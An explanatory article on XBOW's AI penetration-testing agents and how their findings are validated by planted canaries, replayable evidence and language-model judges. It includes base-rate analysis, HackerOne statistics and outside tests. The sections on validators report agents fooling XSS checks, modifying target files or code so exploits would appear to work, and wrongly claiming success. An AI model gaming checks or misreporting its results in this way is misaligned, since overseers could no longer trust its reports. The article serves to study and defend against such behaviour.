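# Nico Waisman on validating AI-found vulnerabilities before reporting them

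## Waisman's argument for proof before reporting

Nico Waisman is the chief information security officer (CISO) of XBOW, a company whose AI agents attack web applications to find security flaws. In posts and interviews since 2025, he has argued that an AI's findings should pass an automated test before anyone has to read them, because language models produce too many false ones for people to sort by hand.

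Waisman has worked in security for more than twenty years. SC Media's *Finding Large Bounties with Large Language Models* (2025) lists leadership posts at Immunity, Cyxtera Technologies (which bought Immunity in 2018), the code-analysis company Semmle and GitHub, and then the post of CISO at the ride-hailing company Lyft. In *From HackerOne's leaderboard to the NYSE Floor*, Waisman (2025) recalled saying yes at once when Oege de Moor, the creator of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, called with the plan that became XBOW, which was to make security testing fully autonomous.

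XBOW sells penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to find its vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should not allow. A human tester might spend three weeks on a test and hand over a written report. An XBOW customer names a web application and sets the terms of the attack, and XBOW's AI agents work on it for a couple of hours. Waisman told theCUBE (2026), a streamed interview programme, that the customer then gets the findings and a log of every action the agents took. The agents run on language models from outside laboratories, and XBOW switches models as better ones appear.

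XBOW tested its agents in bug bounty programs, in which organisations offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities in their systems. In 2025 it reached the top of the US ranking of people who send reports through HackerOne, a platform that hosts many of these programs. Someone on the receiving end has to triage every report, deciding whether the flaw is real, new and worth fixing, and that takes knowledge of the product. Nitu, in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, a post for the software company Splunk, lists what even an AI assistant would have to learn before it could triage reliably, including the product's architecture, its known false positives (reports of flaws that do not exist) and the rules for duplicates. A plausible report can take a minute to send, but the recipient may need an afternoon to show that it is wrong.

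Waisman makes this case on behalf of XBOW, a company that sells automatically tested findings. XBOW sponsored the March 2026 theCUBE interview in which he gave several of his fullest statements. SiliconANGLE's *Offensive security is entering a full-fledged ‘chaos phase’* (2026), an article from theCUBE's parent company, discloses the sponsorship, says that sponsors have no editorial control, and puts XBOW's valuation at more than $1 billion. XBOW also sponsored Security You Should Know's *Automating Offensive Security with XBOW* (2026), a podcast episode with Waisman, advertised in its description as covering testing without "false-positive avalanches". A company banner above Waisman's 2025 post offered a test that would be free if it produced no finding confirmed by exploiting the vulnerability.

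### From precision to proof

In June 2025 Waisman wrote, in XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, that AI can discover many kinds of vulnerability very effectively and that "the real challenge isn’t always detection". The harder problem is precision, the share of reported vulnerabilities that are real. If a tool files a hundred reports and twenty are sound, its precision is 20 percent, and whoever reads them wastes effort on the other eighty. Automated scanners had this problem long before language models. Waisman thought models made it more serious, because a model can generalise well from one system to another and still get the technical details of a particular case wrong. A year later, XBOW (2026) made a stronger claim when it advertised a dinner with Waisman. In the company's wording, models such as Anthropic's Mythos had made discovery easy and noise was now the bottleneck.

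Capable models can report flaws that are not there because they are, as Waisman told theCUBE, "constantly trying to please you". A model asked for a vulnerability tends to report one. Letting it run commands to check its own finding does not solve the problem. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an AI researcher at XBOW and a professor at New York University, gave an example in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference. An agent seemed to have read a target's password file, which would be a serious breach, but because of a quoting mistake in its command, it had read the file on its own machine. Dolan-Gavitt was describing the models of 2025, but Waisman repeated the complaint in March 2026, in the same interview in which he called Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model from Anthropic, "amazing".

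These false reports go to teams that already get more warnings from many different tools than they can use. Waisman said real impact is hard to make out among all the signals, and his test for it is whether an attacker can use the flaw to get into the customer's systems. A working exploit shows that an attacker can. The recipient can follow "two, three steps" and see whether the break-in works, instead of weighing an argument about the code.

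An exploit shows that a flaw exists and that an attacker can reach it, but judging how much the flaw matters also requires knowledge of the organisation that the exploit does not provide. A break-in to a forgotten test server, for example, may expose nothing of value. Waisman partly addresses this in later statements. According to XBOW's *A Conversation with Nico Waisman*, the company's summary of a podcast interview, he wants security teams to keep an accurate model of their systems, of where sensitive data sits and of how far damage could spread, so that agents can tell theoretical findings from urgent ones.

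A failed attempt at an exploit is weaker evidence still. Waisman recalled that as software gained defences over the past twenty years, the time between finding a bug and exploiting it grew longer. AI is now shortening that time, but an agent with only a few hours will still fail to exploit some real flaws. Requiring proof before reporting leaves those flaws unreported, and a more patient attacker may exploit them.

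Meanwhile, people are producing more and larger applications by describing them to an AI ("vibe coding"). Waisman told theCUBE that security testing has to keep up and be very precise "because we cannot afford false positive anymore". In his 2025 post, he said the CISOs he talks to lack bandwidth, not motivation.

The harm false reports do depends on volume. Suppose a team can examine forty reports a week. If it receives thirty, it can read them all, and the false ones are only an irritation. If it receives four hundred and one in twenty is real, it will find about two real flaws a week, because each false report it opens takes the place of another that might have been real. A filter that removed nearly all the false reports would let the team handle all twenty real flaws with time left over. The team's capacity still limits the gain, however. If two hundred of the four hundred are real,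 even a perfect filter leaves a hundred and sixty waiting. In *AI floods security teams with findings*, Kara Sprague (2026) places the advantage in what happens after the findings arrive, though Sprague is chief executive of HackerOne, which has a commercial interest in that stage.

### Why wrong guesses can be useful

In October 2025 Waisman appeared on the podcast Application Security Weekly, whose notes at SC Media describe XBOW as ready to "even welcome" hallucinations, the things that language models make up. *Finding Large Bounties with Large Language Models*, XBOW's summary of the episode, explains that hallucinations lead agents to try unconventional attacks, some of which uncover previously unknown vulnerabilities. Welcoming them is consistent with the complaint about false positives as long as a rigorous check follows.

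Suppose that one wild idea in five hundred is right. If a person has to spend half an hour checking each, finding one real flaw takes 250 hours, and a sensible team will instruct its agents to be more cautious. If a machine tests the ideas and discards the 499 bad ones, the person sees one report with a demonstration attached. Caution is then the worse choice, because it suppresses the occasional good idea along with the rest. Rejected ideas can also be useful, since Waisman says XBOW's validators (separate automated checks that accept or reject an agent's claim) can return a false claim to the agent, which then tries again.

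Proof before reporting saves human attention, but it still takes money and carries risk. In a 2025 interview for CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, De Moor said that XBOW's bounty earnings did not yet cover the cost of running the system, which he called "quite compute intensive and not cheap". Agents also try their ideas on live applications, where a bad idea can do harm. Waisman told theCUBE that XBOW's software has to keep the agents from, for example, deleting tables in a customer's database.

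When the agents produce more bad ideas, the check is also more likely to let one through.

### The base-rate argument

Dolan-Gavitt gave a statistical reason why a fairly good check is not good enough. The talk introduced it with a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time, both for people who have a disease and for people who do not. One person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone tests positive: how likely is it that this person is ill? Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

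P(ill | positive) = P(positive | ill) × P(ill) / P(positive)

The top of the fraction is 0.99 × 0.0001. The bottom counts everyone who tests positive, including the 1 percent of healthy people wrongly flagged, and comes to about 0.0101. The result is just under 1 percent. Healthy people so outnumber sick ones that even a small error rate among them produces far more false positives than true ones. Dolan-Gavitt's point was that vulnerabilities are also rare, so a test for them must be extremely accurate or almost every alarm will be false.

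The same proportions apply to software. Suppose a set of applications has 1,000,000 places where a flaw might be, and 100 of them contain one. A test that is right 99 percent of the time flags 99 of the flaws and misses one. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,900 sound places, which adds 9,999 false alarms. At fifteen minutes per alarm, one person would need about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, to check them all and find the 99 flaws. The table varies the rates of missed flaws and false alarms separately.

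| Real flaws the test catches | False-alarm rate at sound places | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 99 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 100 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 99 | about 100 | about 50% |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99 | about 1 | about 99% |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 | about 1 | about 98% |

The second row shows that catching every flaw does little for precision, which improves substantially only with a much lower false-alarm rate. The bottom row shows that a test can miss half of all real flaws even when almost all its reports are correct, so a claim of high precision doesn't mean the test found most of the flaws.

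This applies to XBOW only if real flaws are rare among the things being tested. That assumption is reasonable for a search through every page and input field of an application, but less so for a list that an agent has already narrowed down. If one candidate in five is real, about 96 percent of those that pass the same 99 percent test will be real, and the problem largely disappears. The quality of the agents' candidates therefore matters a great deal, and a policy of welcoming hallucinations lowers it.

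The other assumption is that errors are independent. The averages in the table hold without it, but it becomes crucial when someone runs several checks in a row to reach a very low false-alarm rate. Three independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100, will together wrongly flag only one sound place in a million and still catch 97 of the 100 real flaws. But a language model that misreads the code once will probably misread it the same way when asked the same question again, so the combined false-alarm rate of three such checks may stay close to 1 in 100.

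This is a good reason to want a check that works differently from the agent whose claim it tests. Dolan-Gavitt reported that asking a language model whether a vulnerability is real gives very high false-positive rates. XBOW instead had the model supply evidence and used ordinary program code, with no AI in it, to examine that evidence. Dolan-Gavitt added that this might become unnecessary, since Google and OpenAI had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with models that verified their own work. Under the same arithmetic, a language model would work well as the judge if its false-alarm rate were low enough.

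The arithmetic cannot show that anyone can build a check this accurate. De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW's false-positive rate varied between 0 and 10 percent, depending on the type of vulnerability. If he meant the share of findings that turn out to be false, the upper figure corresponds to 11 false alarms beside the 99 true ones in the example above, or one for roughly every 90,000 sound places. That is far better than 1 in 100 but much worse than one in a million. Casey Ellis, the founder of the bounty platform Bugcrowd, suggested in the same article why such rates are achievable: the flaws these agents find are relatively easy to test for and to confirm by program. It is much harder to write a test for a flaw in which an application permits something its owner never intended.

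The medical comparison also leaves out a difficulty that Dolan-Gavitt has described elsewhere. Language models sometimes try to deceive their own validators, according to *War Stories with Brendan Dolan-Gavitt*, XBOW's summary of a podcast episode. Unlike a patient's blood sample, an agent can adapt to the test. If it keeps trying until a validator accepts its claim, it can end up finding the validator's mistakes, and a false-alarm rate measured on ordinary errors will then be too low.

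## How XBOW's validators test a claimed exploit

XBOW separates finding a flaw from deciding whether it is real. As Waisman described it to theCUBE, an agent attacks one section of a website and submits a claim when it finds a possible vulnerability. A validator then checks the claim as "a second pair of eyes". If the validator accepts it, the customer gets the finding; otherwise, the claim goes back to the agent.

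In his June 2025 post for XBOW, Waisman called the validators "automated peer reviewers" and wrote that some use a language model while others are purpose-built programs. Dolan-Gavitt's Black Hat talk two months later was about the programs, which make deterministic checks by applying fixed rules in ordinary code. Some checks rely on a secret hidden in the target beforehand, and others test evidence the agent provides.

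### Planted canaries

A canary is a hard-to-guess string placed where an attacker should not be able to read it. An agent that produces the string has almost certainly gained unauthorized access. Dolan-Gavitt built canaries from a UUID, a long identifier that in its usual random form has about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, so guessing one is impractical.

The hiding place determines what the canary can prove. XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens*, a guide for customers, lists four:

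- A file on the server's disk, outside the folders that the web server publishes, shows that an attacker can read files or run commands on the machine.
- A record in a test table shows SQL injection, in which an attacker's input runs as a database command.
- A page on a server that only internal machines can reach shows server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets the application to fetch something on their behalf.
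- A string inside the application itself, such as in another user's private settings, shows that the application reveals things to the wrong people.

The agents must have no other way to learn the string. According to the guide, XBOW keeps the canary with the customer's settings and gives the test coordinator, which runs the attack, only the canary's location and SHA-256 hash. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint that is easy to compute from a string, but nobody can feasibly recover a long random string from its hash. XBOW checks whatever the agents find against the hash, so it can recognise the right answer without giving it to the attacking side.

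The customer has to keep the canary out of log files, error messages and any source code shared with XBOW. One example in the guide uses an administrator's email address as the secret, which is weaker than a random string. An agent that had seen a few of the company's addresses might guess it without breaking into anything.

### Evidence that ordinary code can replay

A bug bounty participant cannot plant a file on the target's server. For these targets, XBOW asks the agent for a particular kind of evidence and tests it with its own code.

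One flaw XBOW tests for is cross-site scripting (XSS), which lets an attacker's code run in another user's browser on a trusted site. The agent submits a web address, along with a saved browser state if the page requires a login. XBOW's code then tests the exploit without using the agent's account of what happened. It opens the address in a headless browser, which a program controls without a visible window, and watches for a dialog box containing an agreed message. It also checks that the dialog came from the site under test, since code running on another site wouldn't show that this one is vulnerable.

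The validator can check some SQL injections by timing. The agent must supply two requests, one that should make the database pause for one second and one for five. XBOW's code sends both and times the responses itself. If the second takes about four seconds longer, the input very probably reached the database as a command. A busy server could cause a similar delay by chance. Dolan-Gavitt warned that heuristic checks for SQL injection, file reading and SSRF, which need no canary, have somewhat more false positives.

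In cache poisoning, an attacker gets a site to store a bad page and serve it to later visitors. To allow for chance variation, XBOW's check first sends a normal request ten times and discards responses that vary on their own. It then tests whether an altered request leaves behind an error page that a normal request would receive.

Dolan-Gavitt says this works because language models are more flexible than older scanners. If an application expects its input in an unusual encoding, the agent can work that out and still deliver the two timed requests. The code that checks them doesn't have to account for the encoding.

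A validator's designer also has to choose between accepting more false findings and rejecting more real ones. Dolan-Gavitt's example was a flaw that lets an attacker read any file on a server. The validator could require a request that returns the server's password file. That is easy to supply, but a page that displays a sample password file might pass too. Or the validator could require a program that takes any file name and returns that file from the server. The sample page would fail this test, but so might a real flaw that exposes only one folder (a false negative). Since real flaws are rare among the places an agent might test, the stricter test makes sense for automatic reporting. A customer more worried about missing a real flaw might prefer the looser one and pay somebody to read the extra reports.

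### How agents have fooled validators

Dolan-Gavitt described three cases in which an agent satisfied an XSS validator without finding a flaw. Each time, the validator had a mistake. One version did not check what type of address it was opening, another ran with one of the browser's protections switched off, and a third accepted a weaker signal than a dialog box. He explained, "Cheating is easier than finding 0day!" (A 0day is a previously unknown vulnerability.)

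Canaries resist this better because an agent can't make up a random string it has never seen. A dialog box only shows that some code ran, and there are many ways to make code run.

In *RECEIPT*, Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026) measured how much the design of an XSS check matters. The team, at the University of California, Berkeley, used the coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, to look for XSS in 27 open-source applications. They changed only the check, adding one safeguard at a time.

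| How the team checked the agent's claims | Reports | Real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent judged its own work | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| A browser check for running code | 111 | 10 | 9% |
| As above, on a fresh copy of the application | 67 | 13 | 19% |
| As above, with limits on the attacker's and victim's actions | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| As above, with separate attacker and victim accounts | 14 | 14 | 100% |

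Replacing the agent's opinion with a browser test greatly lowered the share of reports that were real. The agent had direct access to the machine running the application, and it often changed the database or files so that its code would run. Starting from a fresh copy removed those changes. Limits on actions allowed the attacker only to send web requests and the victim only to do what an ordinary user does, such as click or scroll. Separate accounts ruled out cases where the agent had used an administrator's powers or attacked only itself. The number of real flaws found also rose, from 5 to 14, because an agent that judged its own work often stopped early, believing it had succeeded.

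XBOW's agents would not normally have that kind of access to a customer's live site, so the 9 percent figure does not apply to them, though the problem with accounts might. The browser check in Dolan-Gavitt's talk confirms that code ran on the right site, but not that an attacker could make it run for somebody else.

### The Docker Hub experiment

Dolan-Gavitt's team used the validators to search open-source software on a large scale. Docker Hub is a public library of images, which are packages containing a program and everything it needs to run. XBOW could use these images to start its own copy of an application and plant canaries in it.

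The team ranked about 25 million repositories by how likely they were to hold a realistic web application, using download counts, stars, last update date and image size. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also judged whether the contents looked like a web application, whether the project was mature and whether the planned attacks made sense for it. Agents then attacked each chosen image 100 times for each class of flaw: file reading or command execution, XSS, SSRF and, if the application used a database, SQL injection. An image with a database went through 400 attempts. The agents could read the application's code, which improved their results.

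Even with canaries, the team had to change default passwords, because otherwise many agents retrieved the canary string by logging in as the administrator. The string was genuine, but it showed only that the default password still worked.

By August 2025, the team had reported 174 vulnerabilities. Dolan-Gavitt counted 22 that had received identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and 154 still pending, which add up to 176 rather than 174. One of the 22 was an SSRF flaw in the database Apache Druid, which an agent proved by fetching a canary from an internal server. About 650 more findings were waiting to be reported. Tracking down maintainers and sending them the reports had been the hardest part to automate, and the maintainers of MapProxy, one of the affected projects, had not replied after 90 days.

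Reflected XSS, in which a crafted link carries the attacker's code, made up 46 percent of the reports. Stored XSS, in which the application saves the code and serves it to later visitors, added 6 percent. About half the reports were therefore XSS, and agents had learned to fool the XSS validators. SQL injection accounted for less than 1 percent.

These numbers show that the method can find many flaws, but they don't establish the "zero false positives" in the talk's title. Grunwald (2025), in *Black Hat*, a report for the German technology site heise, described all 174 as real, although most had not yet received an identifier. The experiment also doesn't measure how many flaws the agents missed, since nobody knew how many the images contained.

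Two 2026 experiments on applications with known vulnerabilities give some idea of how much such systems miss. Lyu and colleagues ran their full system on 45 targets and recovered the known XSS flaw in 36 percent of them. Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues (2026), in *ULYSSES*, tested a system from Carnegie Mellon University that relies on planted secrets much like XBOW's canaries. It proved 10 of 25 known vulnerabilities when the agents knew the type of weakness and the affected component, and only 4 when they did not. Both teams traced the misses mainly to the search, in which the agents failed to locate the flaw or build a working exploit. XBOW's system and budget are different, so its rate could be much better, but a clean result from any such tool means only that its agents did not produce a working exploit.

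### Flaws that depend on what the owner intended

Software for home storage devices often lets users read every file on the machine by design. If an agent retrieves a canary from such a device, the check has correctly confirmed that the file is readable, but there is no vulnerability. Dolan-Gavitt listed this as a remaining kind of false positive.

Access-control errors raise the same difficulty more often. In an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), a user changes an identifier in a request and receives someone else's record. Muñoz (2026) points out in *Getting to “Should I?”, Instead of “Can I?”*, an article for XBOW, that the same response may be correct in one application and a serious breach in another. Muñoz recalls that it took about an hour of reading and asking around to become reasonably confident about one suspected IDOR in a system with no clear documentation.

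A person who knows the application can sometimes decide in advance what would count as a breach. If a tester hides a canary in another user's private profile, any agent that reads it has accessed data the tester marked as off limits. XBOW found a way around the access controls of Redmine, a project-management system, by planting canaries by hand this way. The method works for breaches of confidentiality. It would not detect a flaw that lets customers approve their own refunds, because that flaw reveals no secret.

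Oke and colleagues extended the idea to some unauthorised changes by checking whether a particular database record held a particular value. Someone still has to decide that the record was off limits. The check also doesn't identify which flaw caused the effect, so a report could prove a break-in but attribute it to the wrong code.

### Language models as validators

Where no fixed test exists, XBOW uses a language model to judge whether a finding is a vulnerability. Muñoz described the first version, built for IDORs, in which the model listed arguments for and against and then chose. This worked better than expected, but the model had no information about how the application was supposed to behave. XBOW then added agents that log in under different roles, use the application normally and record what each role can do. The validator compares each claim with that record.

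Muñoz reported that false positives fell significantly but gave no rates. A weakness of the method is that the record shows what the application permits, which may not be what its owner wanted. For example, if every ordinary user can already see the salary list, an exploring agent may record that as normal.

Dolan-Gavitt concluded in 2025 that language models "cannot (yet) be trusted to validate their own findings". That is compatible with XBOW's use of models as validators, as long as the model checking a claim is separate from the agent that made it. The 2026 experiments by Lyu and colleagues support Dolan-Gavitt's conclusion. On the latest versions of 50 applications, an agent that judged its own findings reported 27 XSS flaws, but only 10 were real, and only four of those worked as submitted. The agent had often seen its own text in a page and assumed that the browser would run it. With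 the full external check, the same agent reported 30 flaws, all real.

Oke and colleagues found that when agents judged whether their own exploits had worked, 42 percent of the successes reported by their more elaborate system were real, compared with 19 percent for a simple agent. They gave their planted-secret check a score of 100 percent "by construction", so that figure comes from the check's design, not from a measurement.

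There is less evidence about separate judges. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has a second agent try to disprove each finding. This agent has a different prompt and cannot submit findings of its own. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that setting two agents to disagree worked much better than telling one agent to be careful. A month later, Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) gave figures for the whole process, in which about 12,057 of 20,799 candidate flaws survived validation.

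Cloudflare does some of this checking with ordinary code, which confirms that the files named in a finding exist. Each confirmed finding also needs a demonstration that runs on the original code, because agents had edited the code to make their exploits work. A different model later checks the remaining findings against the way the software is actually deployed. Cloudflare has published figures on how much the process discards, but not on how often it is right, and says that any estimate of the flaws it misses would be speculative.

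Two independent bug hunters, Joseph Thacker and JD, had a more modest result with a bot built only to disprove findings. It cut their false positives from 80 to 60 percent, according to *Harnessing Harnesses, Generate Decoy Environments, Bug Bounty Singularity* in the security newsletter tl;dr sec.

When XBOW got early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it tested whether a stronger model would be a better judge. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, reported that the model was a major advance at finding vulnerabilities but less impressive at validating exploits. It rejected false positives better than many earlier models, but it also rejected some real flaws because the evidence did not formally meet the criteria it had been given. Ziegler called it "not self-sufficient" and said it needed validation infrastructure, which XBOW sells. Ziegler gave no error rates for validation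 but did report accuracy on a related task, judging whether a given script is safe to run against a live site. Mythos Preview was right 77.8 percent of the time and the older Opus 4.6 81.2 percent, partly because Mythos Preview applied the rules too literally and missed their purpose.

XBOW nevertheless relies on AI models to confirm most types of flaw. In November 2026, *Vulnerability classification*, part of XBOW's documentation, listed 54 classes of exploitable vulnerability. Fifteen, including XSS, SQL injection and SSRF, had a deterministic check. For the other 39, including IDOR and business-logic errors (flaws in what an application permits), AI agents confirmed the findings, and the company warned that "some false positives are possible".

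In the XBOW blog post *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?*, Ciccone (2026) wrote that most of the validators' checks are deterministic. That could be true of the checks XBOW actually runs, since some classes come up far more often than others, but deterministic checks do not cover most of the classes on the list. XBOW also makes stronger claims that the list does not support. In its guide to reading results, it promises that validated findings contain no false positives. On its home page, it states that a deterministic check confirms findings in all generally available classes, yet 35 of the 39 classes that depend on AI agents are generally available. A customer who wants to know whether code or a model confirmed a finding has to look up its class.

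## The HackerOne results, an outside test and the role of human review

XBOW entered HackerOne because it had chosen the targets in all its earlier tests. It had begun with practice challenges and a set of 104 realistic scenarios, then moved on to open-source software, including the applications from Docker Hub, where the agents could read the source code. Waisman wrote in his June 2025 post for XBOW that people wanted to know how the agents would do against live systems visible to them only from the outside. On HackerOne, the companies that own the systems judge the reports.

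In *XBOW on HackerOne*, Waisman (2025) wrote that the company released each new capability on the platform and used the responses to reduce false positives. The totals therefore combine results from successive versions of the system, and the later versions may have been more accurate than the totals suggest. XBOW's *AI Hacking Agent and Human in the Loop with Diego Jurado*, a summary of a podcast interview with one of its security researchers, describes HackerOne as a large-scale training ground. Jurado said in the interview that XBOW prioritized reducing false positives over finding as many flaws as possible.

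### Choosing targets and reaching first place

HackerOne offered hundreds of thousands of targets, far more than XBOW could attack. XBOW used language models and some manual work to extract each program's rules. It then scored the targets on signals such as login forms, defences, the technology in use and how much of the application the agents could reach. Large programs often contain near-copies of one site, so XBOW compared page content and screenshots to avoid attacking the same application repeatedly. XBOW made some mistakes with the rules, and one program that did not allow automatic scanners removed it.

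In June 2025, XBOW led HackerOne's US ranking. In August, Waisman announced that it had also come first worldwide for the second quarter. He thought this was enough to show that an AI could match human hackers, and said XBOW would stop pursuing rank and focus on testing customers' software before release. It would still use HackerOne to try experimental features.

First place is weak evidence of accuracy. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne awards reputation points for the number and complexity of the flaws a participant helps to resolve. This gives a company that can attack thousands of sites at once an advantage over a person working alone. HackerOne responded by ranking companies separately from individuals. It also measures accuracy with a Signal score, which reflects how often a participant's reports are valid, according to HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*. Waisman's June post does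 not include XBOW's Signal score but gives the status of almost every report.

### How program owners judged the reports

By Waisman's count, XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. The categories he listed add up to 1,044, and he did not account for the rest. Owners had not yet decided on 158 of the 1,044 (33 new and 125 pending), which leaves 886 with an outcome.

| Outcome | Reports | Share of the 886 |
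|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 15% |
| Triaged: acknowledged but not resolved | 303 | 34% |
| Duplicate of another report | 208 | 23% |
| Informative: no fix needed | 209 | 24% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 4% |

Owners accepted 433 reports, or 49 percent, counting both resolved and triaged ones. Most triaged reports went to vulnerability disclosure programs, which take reports but usually pay nothing. A duplicate is normally a real flaw that somebody else reported first, and no validator can know about a report in someone else's queue. Counting duplicates as real brings the total to 641, or 72 percent. The other 245 reports, 28 percent, were informative or not applicable.

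In the same post, Waisman wrote that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" as a real and actionable problem. This is inconsistent with his own figures, since the owners had not decided on 158 reports and had not accepted the 245. He also referred to "thousands of validated vulnerabilities", although XBOW had submitted only about a thousand reports.

Still, 28 percent is only an upper limit on the false-positive rate. Waisman explained that many of the informative reports described flaws that a program's rules excluded, such as cache poisoning or problems in another company's software, so a report could be correct but unwanted. He did not say how many were of this kind. If all the informative reports were, at most 36 of the 886 reports were false, or 4 percent. If none were, as many as 28 percent could have been false.

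If de Moor's range of 0 to 10 percent for XBOW's false positives applies to the reports XBOW sent, at most about 89 of the 886 were false positives, and at least 156 of the 245 were real but unwanted. CyberScoop does not explain how XBOW measured the range or whether it describes findings before or after human review.

The distinction matters less to the recipient, who still has to read an unwanted report, check it against the rules and close it. XBOW's validators tested whether an exploit worked, which doesn't establish whether the people running the program want a report about it.

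Waisman also listed severity ratings from the previous 90 days: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. These add up to 885, more than all the accepted reports and duplicates combined. At least 244 of the ratings must therefore belong to reports that owners had closed as informative or not applicable, or had not yet decided on, so the 885 ratings are not all for confirmed flaws.

### The people who checked the reports first

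XBOW's security team reviewed every report before sending it. HackerOne's *Welcome, Hackbots* requires human experts to investigate and confirm everything an AI bug hunter finds before submitting it. The owners' decisions therefore measure the validators and XBOW's reviewers together.

XBOW does not appear to have published the share of validated findings that its reviewers rejected, and Waisman gave no such figure in either of his 2025 posts about the campaign. Without it, the number of reports HackerOne received cannot show how much of the filtering the validators did. If the validators passed 1,100 findings and the reviewers rejected 40, HackerOne would have received 1,060 reports, and the validators would deserve nearly all the credit. HackerOne would have received the same number if the validators passed 3,000 and the reviewers rejected 1,940, but the reviewers would then have done most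 of the filtering. Waisman wrote that the team reviewed the findings to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools, and that it was a privilege to wake up each morning and read creative new exploits.

XBOW's reviewers also let through some reports that they later withdrew. The company's own team closed most of the 36 reports marked not applicable.

Waisman's description of XBOW as needing "no human input" fits the attack better than the campaign as a whole. People helped choose the targets and read the findings at the end, and de Moor told CyberScoop that engineers also adjust the system when a task takes more than 100 attempts. The accepted flaws are no less real, but because of this human involvement, the campaign cannot show how accurate XBOW would have been if its agents had sent reports directly.

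### Did the agents find only the easy flaws?

The reports also covered a selected set of flaws, because an agent that must prove its findings will report those that are easy to prove. The owners' decisions therefore provide little evidence about flaws that are harder to prove. Casey Ellis, who had pointed out how easy the reported types of flaw are to confirm, added that the internet is full of them, which suits a machine that can search continuously.

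Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that tools like XBOW excelled in volume but not yet in "business impact". HackerOne gives flaws an impact score from 1 to 50, and Prins put XBOW's at around 17, which reflected a focus on flaws of low to medium severity. He gave workflow loopholes as an example of what such tools miss. In these, an attacker uses the application's own steps to do something its owner never intended, and finding them requires understanding the business. Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US federal government, looked at XBOW's HackerOne profile and saw mostly "surface material", such as data leaks and cross-site scripting.

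If they are right, XBOW's acceptance rate applies only to the part of security testing where checking was already easiest, and it would be a mistake to expect the same rate for business-logic flaws. HackerOne has an interest in this argument because its business depends on companies continuing to pay for human researchers. But according to XBOW's own documentation, XBOW relies on AI judgment for most classes of flaw, which supports the part of the argument about proof.

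However, the critics confused how easy a flaw is to confirm with how much damage it can do. A canary can easily confirm, for example, that an attacker can run commands on a server, which is a serious flaw. Ellis himself said that the impact of these flaws varied widely. De Moor rejected the description of XBOW's findings as simple and promised to publish more complex examples. Waisman's June post already included a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, a Palo Alto Networks product for connecting to company networks remotely. The flaw affected more than 2,000 machines.

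A much harder finding followed in 2026, when XBOW combined three previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser into one attack. Loading a web page on Windows was enough for the attacker's code to run outside the browser. Google confirmed and fixed the flaws and paid XBOW $250,000, its highest reward for a Chrome exploit, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). XBOW built the winning version in six days in August, at a cost of about $40,000 in AI charges. It had prepared for months beforehand, including two months on an earlier Chrome attack.

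People did a good deal of this work. Dolan-Gavitt (2026) wrote in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol searched the source code, tested ideas and developed the exploits. XBOW's researchers picked the targets, gave the agents context, challenged their results, redirected their searches and decided which flaws to combine. Dolan-Gavitt estimated that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months for the same work.

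The Chrome attack is good evidence that XBOW's agents can find more than shallow flaws, at least when an expert directs them. It does not answer the point about proof, because although the attack took great skill to find, anyone can see whether it works. In XBOW's demonstration, a web page opens the Windows calculator, which no web page should be able to do. A flaw that depends on what the application's owner intended is not so easy to confirm.

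### Doyensec's comparison with Aikido

In spring 2026 the security consultancy Doyensec tested XBOW against Aikido, a rival AI penetration-testing service, and checked every finding by hand. Aikido paid for the work. Carettoni and Trummer state in *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms* that Aikido had some say in the test's constraints and could decide whether to publish the whole study or only cite parts of it, but had no part in collecting or presenting the results.

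Doyensec narrowed a public list of self-hosted software to 442 web applications. It picked two at random, the user suggestion tool Fider and the photo gallery Photoview. Doyensec bought a $4,000 test of each application from each company and gave both services the source code. Its researchers then reviewed the code behind each finding and tried the exploit where they could. A different researcher handled each service's findings, and a colleague reviewed the work.

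| | Aikido: true | Aikido: false | XBOW: true | XBOW: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fider | 17 | 2 | 24 | 1 |
| Photoview | 32 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Both | 49 | 2 | 31 | 1 |

In *Aikido vs XBOW*, Aikido's article about the results, Frelas gives false-positive rates of 4 percent for Aikido and 3 percent for XBOW. In its paper, Doyensec calculated these rates by dividing false findings by true ones. Dividing by all reported findings, the more usual measure of precision, gives the same rounded numbers. One more false finding would have doubled XBOW's rate, so the test cannot show which service is more precise. It does support the claim that XBOW's reports are mostly real, since outsiders checked the findings and the sponsor had no reason to flatter XBOW.

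The two services mostly found different things. Doyensec matched only three findings between them on Fider and four on Photoview, which leaves about 73 distinct true findings. XBOW reported 31 of them and missed 42, despite its high precision. The count is rough because Carettoni and Trummer suspected that a closer look would reveal more overlap, and because seven of XBOW's findings on Fider had the same underlying cause.

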